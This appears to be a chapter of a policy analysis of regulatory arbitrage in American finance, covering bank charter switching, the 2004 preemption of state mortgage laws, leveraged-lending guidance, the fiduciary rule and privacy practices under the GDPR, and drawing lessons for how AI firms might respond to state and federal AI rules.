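Countrywide Financial, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, is the best-known case of a firm that chose a new supervisor. In 2007 it gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, a kind of savings institution, under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Agarwal and colleagues cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which linked the move to closer scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals by its previous supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and to the Federal Reserve's poor opinion of one of Countrywide's riskier types of mortgage. The OTS depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and those fees were falling. According to *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin 2019), it let Countrywide change the terms of problem loans and so delay foreclosures, which made the company look healthier than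 it was. Countrywide sold itself to Bank of America in 2008, and Congress abolished the OTS in 2010. But Countrywide had made most of its bad loans before it switched, so its new supervisor cannot have caused them.

Studies of many banks differ on how typical this was. Rosen counted 2,298 changes of federal supervisor from 1977 to 2003. About 11 percent of banks switched at least once, but only 0.7 percent did in an average year, even though switching is quick. He excluded the third of switches that followed mergers and compared the remaining switchers with banks that never switched, over the five years before and after each change.

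Before 1992, switching regulators made little difference to banks' performance. Among banks that switched from 1992 on, return on assets rose by about 0.2 percentage points, roughly a fifth of its earlier average, between the year before the switch and five years after it. Of the banks that switched through 2001, 1.46 percent failed within five years, compared with the 1.82 percent predicted from their condition at the time of the switch. Rosen concludes that regulators competed usefully by letting banks find a supervisor that suited them. He also notes that Whalen (2002), in a working paper for the OCC, found lower returns and higher risk at banks that changed charters.

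Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. He counted only moves between national and state charters, which replace all of a bank's examiners. A national bank's chance of a poor rating (3, 4 or 5) fell from 12 percent to about 5 percent if it moved to a state charter, and a state bank's fell from 13 percent to about 4 percent if it moved the other way. This improvement in both directions fits the idea that regulators treat new arrivals gently, and it can't be explained simply by one side being more lenient.

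The same pattern would appear if better banks were more likely to switch. To account for this, Rezende calculated the fees each bank would pay under each charter if they depended only on its size, not its rating. Fee schedules have jumps in them (New York's rises sharply at $50 million in assets), which push some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their safety. With this adjustment, the chance of a poor rating after a switch fell almost to zero. That figure deserves caution. It hardly changed when Rezende used different fees, and he acknowledges that the larger effect comes mostly from the form of the statistical model.

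His evidence on failures does not depend on fees. Among banks with the top rating at the end of 2006, those that had switched charters in the previous four years failed about three times as often from 2007 to 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, switchers failed about 50 percent more often. From 1998 to 2012, a recent switch was associated with an increase in a bank's yearly chance of failure from 0.27 percent to 0.74 percent, after allowing for its rating and finances. These results suggest that switchers' ratings were too generous, though they don't show that switching caused failures.

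The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do, because Rosen compared switchers with their own predicted risk, while Rezende compared them with other banks that had the same rating. In one of Rosen's tests, banks that switched after 1991 failed more often than banks with similar accounts. He says their higher profits made them look safer than they were, though he thinks they were still safer than if they had not switched. His failure data also end in 2004, before the crisis. In his later period only 0.17 percent of switchers failed, or one or two banks, which is too few to draw strong conclusions about risk.

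A bank can also gain from switching without anyone intending to be lenient. An OCC official later said that when Vineyard Bank moved to a national charter in 2006, the agency did not know about steps the bank's previous regulators had taken to deal with its problems. Silverton Bank went 17 months between full examinations after it switched in 2007, although the limit was 12. Its rating then fell from 2 to 5 in one step, and it failed in 2009.

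The timing of Colonial Bank's 2008 change of regulator is harder to attribute to oversight. The Alabama bank had already changed supervisors in 1997 and 2003. In August 2007, OCC examiners found serious risks in its loans and management, and the agency began preparing a downgrade and a formal order to stop unsafe practices. Colonial obtained a state charter in June 2008, before the OCC had imposed the order, and failed 14 months later in one of the largest bank failures of the crisis.

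### Cost or leniency?

Banks give more ordinary reasons for switching. Managers told researchers they wanted additional powers, lower compliance costs or easier national expansion. When Fifth Third Bank moved to a national charter in 2019, it said one national supervisor would be more efficient than state-by-state examination. Small banks have mostly switched from national to state charters, drawn by lower fees and by state officials who, as one law professor told Mullin, are more likely to answer the phone.

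Rezende's results partly support these accounts. A typical increase in the OCC's fees relative to a state's raised the share of national banks moving to state charters from 1.59 to 2.22 percent a year. Banks also kept switching after the government made it harder to escape enforcement that way. In July 2009 the federal bank regulators said they would not consider switching requests from banks facing serious enforcement action, and Congress put similar limits into law the next year. Mullin reports that since the crisis about 25 banks a year have moved to state charters and two a year to national ones, and few of these can have been escaping an enforcement order.

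Most switches are therefore probably about cost, access or expansion, but a minority of banks switch to escape a supervisor who has found something wrong. An average can hide that minority, which includes some of the banks whose failure costs the most. The same is likely when a rule is lifted. If most lenders keep testing their scoring models, the average will look reassuring, even though the lenders with the most biased models have the most to gain by stopping.

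### Investment advisers moved by law

A 2012 change in the oversight of investment firms came close to a pure test of weaker federal enforcement. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, moved firms managing between $25 million and $100 million for clients from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state securities regulators. Congress wanted to free SEC staff to oversee hedge funds and other private funds. The firms had no say in the move, and their legal duties, including the fiduciary duty to put clients' interests first, did not change.

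Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, followed about 90,000 individual advisers from 2009 to 2014. The advisers worked for 2,089 firms that moved to state oversight and 4,683 firms with less than $1 billion under management that stayed with the SEC. The study compares the change in client complaints at the firms that moved with the change at the firms that stayed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the recovery of the stock market.

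In an average year, 1.07 percent of advisers received a complaint. After the move, the rate at the transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30 to 40 percent of the average. The complaints cited violations of fiduciary duty more often. Across all advisers, the rate fell from 1.69 percent in 2009 to 0.68 percent in 2014, so the estimate measures a gap that opened between the groups and lasted through the end of the study.

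An increase in complaints doesn't prove an increase in misconduct. In *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, presented at a conference, Reuter (2018) pointed out that a change of regulator could alter the chance of detecting real misconduct and the number of false alarms. State regulators might be better than the SEC at encouraging local clients to come forward. But Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose most in states whose regulators had the weakest budgets, staffing and pay, and among firms located far from the regulator. State regulators also followed up on fewer complaints. If active, well-funded regulators had been drawing out more complaints, the pattern would have been the opposite.

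The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With thousands fewer firms to oversee, the SEC may have watched the remaining ones more closely. If so, part of the gap reflects better conduct among the firms that stayed. Midsize firms in New York and Wyoming stayed with the SEC because those states did not examine advisers, and comparing the transferred firms with these firms gave the same result. That rules out firm size as the cause, but the SEC may also have watched the New York and Wyoming firms more closely.

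The increase was concentrated among advisers with past complaints, firms whose staff were also registered as brokers (and could earn commissions on what they recommended), and firms with mostly unsophisticated clients. Oversight had been having the most effect on these groups, and the cost model predicts the largest cutbacks there. The finding is evidence against the idea that state enforcement automatically replaces a federal agency's, since the states had accepted the same legal duties and still did not match the SEC.

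### Brokers who reappear under another regulator

Individuals can change regulators too. Stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, which works under the SEC. People who sell insurance answer to state insurance departments. The work overlaps, because some insurance products pay returns linked to the stock market. In 2009 the SEC decided to regulate one such product, the indexed annuity, as a security, but the insurance industry persuaded Congress to exempt it the following year.

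Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, matched the records of 1.2 million people who were brokers between 2010 and 2020 with the registers of three other regimes, including 2.3 million insurance sellers. Just over a third of those who left brokerage remained registered in at least one other regime. Brokers were much more likely to change regimes after serious misconduct, such as a regulatory sanction or dismissal over alleged wrongdoing. Those who changed regimes after serious misconduct were more likely than others to commit misconduct again, and disproportionately ended up in state insurance regulation. Women with a record of serious misconduct more often left finance altogether.

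State insurance departments regulate more lightly in several respects. Some act against one in 100 registered sellers a year, others against one in 1,000. Clients can look up a broker's disciplinary record on one national website, but the states have no equivalent for insurance sellers, and few publish individual records. In 2017 FINRA barred a North Carolina broker for life, on findings he denied and appealed. He still held a state insurance registration years later, and until 2020 his firm's website described his long career without mentioning the bar.

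His case also shows a limit of the data. He kept a registration he already held rather than seeking a new regulator. Honigsberg and colleagues could see only current insurance registrations, so they missed people who had tried insurance and left. No one assigned brokers to regimes, so the higher rate of repeat offenses may reflect the people who moved as much as the regime they moved to.

A later paper by Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (2025), comes closer to a natural experiment. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules to push high-risk brokers out of the industry. The paper reports that thousands left, but most stayed in financial services, and 98 percent are now registered with states as insurance sellers. One regulator had tightened its rules while another kept lighter ones. Loosening one layer would reduce the incentive to leave it, but would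 not restore the protection that clients had lost.

### When the business moves and the firms stay put

Activity can also shift to less regulated firms without any firm changing its supervisor. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied American home loans from 2007 to 2015, when the share made by nonbank lenders nearly doubled. These lenders take no deposits, so they escape bank capital requirements and much bank supervision. They still need state licenses and must obey fair-lending law.

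Buchak and colleagues used four changes that burdened banks more in some places than in others: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier loans, and the closure of the OTS, which put thrifts under the stricter OCC. Where local banks were more exposed, they lent less and non-banks filled part of the gap. Countrywide had moved to a more lenient supervisor, whereas the closure of the OTS moved thrifts to a stricter one, and they lost business to lenders it did not supervise.

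In the researchers' model of how borrowers choose lenders and how lenders set rates, regulation accounts for about 60 percent of non-banks' growth and technology for about 30 percent. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other non-banks, which suggests that borrowers were paying for convenience. So even in a market known for regulatory arbitrage, a substantial part of the shift happened because some firms had a product that people preferred.

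The 60 percent estimate is less certain than the evidence from local markets because it depends on the model's assumptions about what else could have made banks lend less. Banks facing lawsuits were also paying for loans they had already made, which is different from responding to a new rule. The study measures the effects of tightening rules. Easing them might not return lending to banks at the same rate, because non-banks would by then have their own customers, staff and software.

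### Marquette and the home state's rules

A bank's location can also determine which state's law governs its loans. In the 1970s the First National Bank of Omaha offered credit cards to people in Minnesota. Nebraska let it charge 18 percent on smaller balances, but Minnesota's limit was 12 percent. Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis, a competitor bound by the Minnesota limit, sued to stop it. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the National Bank Act lets a national bank charge customers in other states the rate its home state allows.

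Minnesota still had its limit, but could no longer apply it to a bank in Nebraska. South Dakota removed its interest limits in 1980, and Citibank moved its card business there from New York. Delaware passed a law to attract card issuers the next year. Congress also gave state-chartered banks the power to export their home state's rates. Two small states thus came to set the terms of credit-card lending for much of the country, as the theory of a race to the bottom predicts when a seller's home rules apply wherever it sells. In 2004 the OCC extended the reach of a national charter again by exempting national banks from many state laws.

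### What an AI firm could use as a charter

A charter gives a firm permission to operate, a supervisor, and in some matters the right to apply its home state's law to customers in other states. No American AI company needs a license to train or sell a model, so it has nothing comparable to exchange. The nearest equivalents each provide only part of what a charter does.

A company can change its state of incorporation, but that mostly changes the law on relations between managers and shareholders. It can also join a regulatory sandbox, such as those in Utah and Texas, which relaxes some of the state's rules while the firm tests a product, but only within that state. EU privacy law comes closer to letting a company choose a charter, because the location of its main European base determines which national authority leads its supervision.

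A lender that uses AI has more options, because it can obtain a bank charter or work with a bank that has one. In a common arrangement, the bank makes the loans at rates its home state allows, and the technology company finds and scores the customers. The OCC has also promoted a national charter for financial technology firms, which state regulators opposed as a way around their consumer protection laws, Mullin reports. A charter can spare the lender some state licensing and interest rules. The lender must still obey the federal ban on credit discrimination, and since 2010 national banks have had more difficulty escaping state consumer protection law.

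The switching seen in banking is a poor guide to how most AI companies will respond to state law, because state AI laws, like Colorado's lending rules, usually apply based on where the customer is. If a state adopted lighter AI rules, as South Dakota did for lending, firms based there would still have to follow Colorado's rules for Colorado customers unless a federal statute like the one behind *Marquette* let them use their home state's rules.

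The evidence on enforcement carries over better to AI rules. Conduct changed both when examiners rotated and when investment advisers were transferred, although no firm had to move and the written rules stayed the same. A lender whose federal regulator stops pursuing a kind of discrimination that state law still forbids is in much the same position as the transferred advisers. Its state attorney general may have a smaller staff and conduct no routine examinations, and a rejected applicant is less likely than an investor to notice that anything went wrong.

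Congress could create an AI charter by letting developers that accept federal supervision opt out of state law. The FRONTIER Act would not do this because it gives developers no choice of regulator. If a later bill offered that choice, the record of banks and brokers suggests it would be worth checking which firms took it first and whether a state had been investigating them.

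## Natural experiments: financial rules lifted while others stayed

The closest historical matches to the position of AI firms today, though none is exact, are three episodes in American finance in which an agency or a court lifted some duties while other rules stayed in force. In 2004 a federal agency freed national banks from state laws on abusive mortgages. In 2018 federal regulators said that their guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies did not bind banks, and in 2025 two of them withdrew it. Also in 2018, a court struck down a Labor Department rule on retirement advice. These episodes differ from the 2012 move of investment advisers from the SEC to the states, after which a different regulator enforced the same duties.

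### The 2004 order on state mortgage laws

In 1994 Congress restricted the terms of very expensive mortgages, but it set the thresholds so high that the law covered only about 1 percent of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit). North Carolina passed a stronger law in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had done the same. Many of these laws limited prepayment penalties, the fees for paying off a loan early, usually by refinancing at a better rate, and many required lenders to check that borrowers could repay.

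In August 2003 the OCC, which supervises national banks, declared that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subprime subsidiary. On January 7, 2004, it issued a rule, effective that February, exempting all national banks and their operating subsidiaries from almost every state law on loan terms. The OCC (2004) argued that differing state laws raised banks' costs and that there was "scant evidence" of predatory lending by regulated banks. It also adopted a federal standard barring consumer loans that relied on the foreclosure value of the borrower's property. The announcement mentioned no federal limit on prepayment penalties to replace the states' limits.

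State laws stopped applying to one group of lenders while federal rules remained, as would happen to AI firms if Congress limited how strict state AI laws could be. Independent mortgage companies and many state banks still had to obey the state laws, so researchers could compare the two groups in the same county in the same month.

*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) examines nearly 7 million mortgages made from 2002 to 2005 and packaged for sale to investors. After national banks were exempted from state lending laws, those in states with strong laws became about 15 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, in a sample where just under a third of loans had one. Their penalty periods grew by four months relative to other lenders', and they became 10 percentage points more likely to make a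 loan whose penalty period would have broken the state's law. Interest-only loans, which the state laws did not forbid, became less common at national banks than at their competitors. Growing recklessness at national banks would not by itself explain why the change followed the limits in state law so closely.

This account explains adjustable-rate loans less well. They rose by 11 points at national banks, although most state laws did not restrict them directly. One possible reason is that a prepayment penalty makes a low introductory rate profitable, because the borrower cannot cheaply leave the loan when the rate goes up.

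Something other than the order could have caused national banks and their competitors to diverge in 2004. To allow for this, Di Maggio and colleagues made the same comparison in states without strong laws, where the order had changed nothing, and subtracted the result. The estimated effect on prepayment penalties shrank but remained substantial. The effect on borrowers' average credit scores shrank more, from a fall of 41 points relative to other lenders' borrowers to a fall of about 10. Much of the move toward weaker borrowers therefore probably had other causes. The researchers estimate that the order accounts for about 10 percent of the growth in loans with features such as prepayment penalties.

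They also found that poorly performing banks were more likely to use the order, much as banks with hidden problems had more to gain from a change of supervisor. Investors made the change easier. Credit-rating agencies had been counting possible violations of state law against pools of mortgages, since penalties could reduce what investors received. After the order, national banks no longer carried that risk, and they became 5 percentage points more likely than other lenders to sell their loans.

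### How lenders that were still bound reacted

New Century, a large subprime lender that was not a national bank, warned investors in its annual report for 2004 that competitors owned by national banks might be exempt from the state laws and take market share from it.

A lender in that position could leave riskier borrowers to the national banks, or compete for them with risky terms that state law did not cover. Di Maggio and colleagues found that many competed. In counties where national banks had made a larger share of loans in 2003, other lenders became 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to offer interest-only loans, adjustable-rate loans and loans that put off repayment of the principal. Their use of prepayment penalties, which the state laws limited, did not change significantly. Other lenders hardly reacted in counties where national banks were a minor presence.

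The still-regulated lenders therefore complied with the state laws but took more risk in ways those laws did not restrict. Their complex mortgages were about 5 percentage points more likely to default in counties where national banks were strong. *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), the final version of the paper, adds that these lenders attracted borrowers with low introductory rates. It measures the growth in prepayment penalties by comparing national banks in states with strong laws to national banks elsewhere. This is sounder than comparing national banks to the still-regulated lenders, which had also changed their behavior.

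Some lenders obtained the exemption by changing their charter or owner. JPMorgan and HSBC moved from state to national charters in 2004, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies, whose loans could then be exempt from the state laws. Some states had also written their laws to exempt their own banks whenever federal banks were exempt. This kept those banks from being at a disadvantage but removed protection from more borrowers.

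### Defaults, and who was to blame

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) tracked defaults on about 1.1 million thirty-year mortgages made from 2002 to 2006. It counted a loan as in default if it fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and used independent mortgage companies to measure how much the market as a whole had worsened.

Before the order, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan were 35 percent lower in a state with a strong law than in one without. Afterwards they were only 14 percent lower. The independent companies' loans in the strong-law states also worsened, but by less. Relative to the independents' change, the national banks' odds of default rose 20 percent, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the order. They found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans, and the national banks' home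 purchase loans did no worse than the independents'. They suggest that the state laws had restricted purchase loans less, so the order lifted fewer restrictions on them. North Carolina's law, for instance, covered only refinancing.

This evidence has several weaknesses. The sample leaves out loans that borrowers had paid off, or lenders had foreclosed on, before December 2006. The results also changed between the 2010 report and the published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), which found the strongest effect in adjustable-rate refinancing, where the report had found almost none. Both versions conclude that the order increased defaults, but the change makes any single figure hard to rely on. A program for state attorneys general, who had fought the order, paid for the 2010 study, according to *New Study Finds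 that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (Americans for Financial Reform, 2010). On the other hand, if the independent companies also loosened their lending because of the order, as Di Maggio and colleagues found, using them as the comparison group understates the order's effect.

In February 2008 the OCC's head, John Dugan, rejected criticism from New York's governor, saying that the worst abuses came from brokers and lenders that only the states supervised. The OCC (2010) later put national banks' share of subprime lending in 2006 at about 10 percent and said their loans had lower foreclosure rates than other subprime loans. Ding and colleagues, however, report that exempt lenders' share of high-cost loans in the strong-law states rose from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007. Their count includes thrifts and subsidiaries, and "high-cost" covers more than the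 OCC's definition of subprime.

Both sides can be right about the loans. Ding and colleagues also found that national banks' loans defaulted less than those of independent companies both before and after the order, but the gap narrowed. The independent companies made worse loans while still subject to state law, so a rule left in place may not cover the most dangerous conduct or may not be strictly enforced.

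The damage also took years to appear. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani 2016) estimates that the order raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006. Fewer borrowers fell behind during the boom, when they could refinance or sell at a profit, so the order would have looked like a success in its first two years. More borrowers fell behind in the bust.

In 2010 Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state consumer law, but the agency still uses it. In 2026 it issued a final rule freeing national banks from state laws that require interest on mortgage escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' money for property taxes and insurance. According to Mondaq's *OCC Finalizes Rules Confirming Preemption of State Mortgage Interest on Escrow Laws*, a federal appeals court reached the same result for New York's law that May, but decisions in two other circuits conflict with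 it.

### Loans to heavily indebted companies

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, often because a private equity firm has borrowed to buy it. In March 2013 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued joint guidance on these loans. For example, the agencies considered debt above six times a company's yearly earnings a concern in most industries. In November 2014 they clarified their expectations by publishing answers to banks' questions.

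The guidance applied to banks but not to the investment funds and finance companies that compete with them. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that it mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified it. Its text had been the same for over a year and a half, so banks seem to have responded when they understood what examiners would criticize.

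Leveraged lending then moved to non-banks. Kim and colleagues did not find that non-banks used laxer lending policies than banks. But non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing business, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks. Here regulators pressed one group, which lost business to competitors the guidance had never covered, whereas in the 2004 episode a single group was freed and gained business.

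The guidance lost much of its authority before anyone withdrew it. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule the agencies should have submitted to Congress. In February 2018 the head of the OCC, Joseph Otting, said that banks could lend outside the guidance if they did so safely. That September the regulators jointly stated that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law.

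It is hard to tell how much these statements changed. By late 2018 the share of new large corporate loans going to companies with debts above six times earnings had passed its 2007 peak. But investors were eager for such loans that year, and non-banks had been free to make them all along. Banks also still had reason to be cautious, because an examiner could criticize a loan as unsafe under the general standards for banks, and the guidance remained the best indication of which loans those would be.

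On December 5, 2025, the OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew the guidance and told banks to rely on general principles of safe lending. They called it "overly restrictive" and blamed it for banks' loss of market share to non-banks, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025). If the complaint is accurate, banks were still holding back seven years after regulators had told them the guidance did not bind. But the agencies had a reason to exaggerate the burden, and banks may have lost market share for other reasons.

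The two agencies replaced the guidance with eight broad considerations and, according to American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance*, left open the possibility of a revised version. The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal, so for a time, at least, a national bank and a state bank supervised by the Federal Reserve had different written instructions for the same loan. However, Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) described it as an open question whether the Federal Reserve's version had any legal effect. If banks under the two sets of instructions then lent differently, that would be some evidence that the guidance itself still mattered.

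The law firm expected the withdrawal to increase competition with non-bank lenders. Banks may not automatically recover the business, because these lenders now have their own investors, staff and relationships with private equity firms. Banks would have to win customers back, while mortgage lenders in 2004 only had to change their loan terms.

### The rule on retirement advice

Many American brokers earn commissions on what they sell, and some products pay them more than others. In April 2015 the Labor Department proposed to extend fiduciary duty to brokers who advise on retirement accounts. It issued the final rule in April 2016, and the basic duty applied from June 2017. In March 2018 a divided federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. Its further conditions, including contracts that would have let clients sue over broken promises, had not yet taken effect. The decision became final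 that June.

Egan, Ge and Tang (2020), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, retirement products that combine investment funds with insurance. They estimate that sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the U.S. Department of Labor proposed its fiduciary rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent, and insurers made low-expense ones more widely available. Using a model of how brokers and clients choose, they conclude that investors were better off.

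InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* compares the first quarter of 2015 with the first quarter of 2016. Total annuity sales fell 19 percent over that period, from $32 billion to $26 billion a quarter. Falling share prices in early 2016 may have put off some buyers, but a general slump does not easily explain why sales of expensive annuities fell so much more than the rest. The whole fall came before the rule was final and more than a year before any broker had to follow it. Firms were preparing for a duty they expected, as banks had prepared their accounts before a federal examiner arrived.

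Both quarters came before the final rule, so the 52 percent figure cannot show whether the improvement lasted after 2018. Brokerages' later decisions give a partial answer. In October 2016, Merrill Lynch, with about 17,000 advisers, became the first of the largest brokerages to announce that it would stop offering commission-based retirement accounts. On August 30, 2018, it said it would allow them again from October 1. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch reverses policy on banning IRA commissions* (2018) reports that executives cited pressure from clients and the new regulatory environment. JPMorgan and Commonwealth Financial, a network of independent advisers, also went back to commissions, according to InvestmentNews' *Turns out commissions are OK at Commonwealth Financial, JPMorgan, Merrill Lynch*.

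While the fiduciary rule was in force, Fidelity's advisers accepted fiduciary duty for one-time recommendations to employers that run retirement plans. After the rule was gone, Fidelity offered a similar one-time service without that duty, according to CFA Institute's *Fiduciary Duty Takes a Step Back* (2018).

Merrill only partly reversed its changes. *Merrill Lynch Does About-Face on Commission Ban* (Padalka, 2018) reports that the firm still kept annuities, the type of product that Egan and colleagues had studied, out of its commission accounts and did not intend to undo the other changes it had made for the rule. It also added supervision of advisers and new disclosures to clients. At firms that brought back commissions on annuities, brokers regained the incentive to sell the expensive ones, although clients could still choose the cheaper products that insurers had introduced.

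Returning to commissions could save some clients money. A client with $100,000 who rarely trades would pay $1,000 every year under a 1 percent annual fee, but $3,000 once under a single 3 percent commission, so the fee account costs more after three years. Merrill's ban had removed one conflict of interest but made some long-term investors pay more. By dropping part of the ban, Merrill may have been correcting an overreaction to the rule.

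The SEC had also proposed another layer of rules in April 2018, a standard for brokers that was likely to allow commissions. *Merrill Lynch Reverses Course on Commissions for Retirement Accounts* describes the firm as acting in anticipation of the SEC's rules. The SEC adopted the standard, Regulation Best Interest, in June 2019. It forbids brokers to put their own interests ahead of the client's but lets them take commissions.

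### Why the responses differed

| | State mortgage laws, 2004 | Guidance on leveraged loans, 2018 and 2025 | Retirement-advice rule, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that remained | A federal lending standard that did not replace the limits on prepayment penalties | A general duty to lend safely | Existing duties of brokers, and a new SEC rule from 2019 |
| Competitors | Still under state law | Non-banks, never under the guidance | Freed at the same time |
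| Cost of going back | Low, a change in loan terms | High, since customers had moved | Low for commissions, higher for redesigned products |
| Response | More loans of the kind the states had restricted | Effect still unclear | Commissions returned, but some limits stayed |

The cases differ most clearly in how closely a remaining rule matched the one withdrawn. National banks still had a federal supervisor, a ban on unfair practices and a standard on foreclosure value, yet prepayment penalties became much more common because none of these limited the penalties as state law had. Brokers expected a new rule on the same conflicts of interest, and Merrill changed its practice to fit it. Likewise, a lender's decision to keep testing its AI model for bias depends less on the number of state AI laws than on whether any of them makes it liable for biased results. A state law that only requires a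 notice to rejected applicants gives the lender little reason to keep testing.

Competition affected both the firms freed from a rule and the firms still bound by it. After 2004, it pushed lenders that still had to obey state law toward risks the law did not cover. Merrill's clients could ask for commission accounts partly because other firms were free to offer them. If Congress exempted only the largest AI developers from state law, smaller ones would be in New Century's position, bound by state law while competing with exempt firms.

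The third difference, the difficulty of going back, fits the decision model but is harder to separate from the other two. National banks already sold loans with prepayment penalties in states that allowed them, so extending those loans to other states cost little. Merrill still had commission accounts outside retirement savings and needed only a few months to restore them for retirement savings. In leveraged lending the barrier was the loss of customers, which regulators cannot undo by withdrawing a document. The three episodes differ in many other ways, and only the 2004 order has a well-matched comparison group of firms it did not cover. The evidence is therefore good that firms use a new freedom where no other rule covers the same conduct, but much thinner on how the difficulty of going back slows them.

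## Measurements of privacy practice: one standard for all users or one per place

Privacy practices are easier to study from outside than lending, because anyone can visit the same website from Boston, Berlin and Los Angeles and compare what it does. Researchers who study lenders depend on loan records that firms or regulators release. Privacy is therefore one of the best-measured cases of firms choosing between one standard for all users and one per place. Most of the measurements follow the introduction of a strict rule in one place, but the 2017 repeal of privacy rules for American internet providers was a withdrawal like those in finance.

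Most of the evidence concerns two laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, before it collects personal data. It also gives people the right to see, correct or delete their data, or take it to a competitor. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since January 2020, lets companies collect data until someone objects, but Californians can stop the sale or sharing of their information. It covers only larger companies and those that trade heavily in data. Neither law generally protects an Ohioan who uses an American website, so a company that gives her the same rights does more than either requires.

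### Reading policies and visiting websites

Some researchers compare the text of privacy policies, either before and after a law takes effect or between a company's American and European sites. Policies are informative because the FTC can punish a company that breaks its promises. But a company may do less or more than its policy promises.

Other researchers use an automated browser, called a crawler, to visit thousands of sites through internet addresses in different places. The crawler records whether each site shows a cookie banner or an opt-out link, and which advertising and tracking companies the page contacts. This measures conduct, but only the part that passes through the visitor's browser, so it misses any data a site sends to an advertiser directly from its own servers. A site may also behave differently if it detects a crawler.

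### Do Americans get European rights?

Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere. Many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter asked whether other services had done the same. He collected the policies of 693 heavily visited websites, weekly where he could, from November 2017 to October 2019. The sample included 357 policies shown to American visitors on sites run from outside the EU and 336 shown to visitors in Germany or Britain.

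The American policies grew by 17 percent on average between April and July 2018, and the European ones by 60 percent. Frankenreiter could match the American and European policies of 67 services. In 33 of these pairs, the European policy's share of new text was at least five percentage points higher. Amazon rewrote its policies for Britain and Germany and left the American one alone. WhatsApp posted a new German policy but did not change its American one until 2020, although its owner, Facebook, had announced new protections for everyone.

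Longer policies don't necessarily protect users more, so Frankenreiter also used hand-coded scores for 150 of the American policies. The coders looked for nine items that the GDPR requires, such as telling people they can have their data deleted, and separately scored what each policy promised Europeans and Americans. In October 2018 the average score was 2.98 for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Fifty-eight policies favored Europeans. Fifty-two promised Europeans more than half of the nine items, and 10 promised Americans that many.

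Some companies gave users different rights by location within a single privacy policy. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but limited several rights to users in Europe. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask the company to erase their information, although American law did not require this. In January 2019 Airbnb limited the right to users "in certain jurisdictions."

Frankenreiter then examined why some sites extended European rights to Americans. If they did so to avoid the cost of running two systems, sites with many European visitors should have been the most likely to do it. Small sites should also have been more likely than large ones, because they have fewer users to cover the fixed cost of a second system. Among the 70 sites that strengthened their protections for anyone, the share of European visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to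 treat everyone alike. For a typical online shop, his model predicts a 40 percent chance of equal treatment with 113 million visitors a month and a 23.5 percent chance with 22 million. Dating and adult sites, whose customers have special reasons to want privacy, were the most likely to treat everyone alike.

Frankenreiter suggests that some firms were responding to customers and that the largest hoped to head off new American regulation. But the sample of 70 is small, and a large company with many connected products may find it harder than a small one to separate its users by region. He also accepts that policy texts don't show changes to a website's design, which are harder to confine to one region. He cites evidence that sites around the world cut their use of outside services after the GDPR took effect.

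Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found much more uniformity. They hand-coded the privacy policies of 177 firms in several industries, and 75 percent used the same policy for their American and European sites. They attribute this mainly to the cost of complying with different standards in different parts of one firm. They found no support for the idea that firms used one policy because they feared punishment if their American policy turned out to cover a European.

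A firm's physical presence in the EU best predicted whether its American policy included European protections. In NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview about the research, Marotta-Wurgler suggests that in-house lawyers and other experts carry norms from one office to another. She adds that firms were more likely to extend protections that were cheap to provide. Davis notes that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR, and that compliance was imperfect even in Europe.

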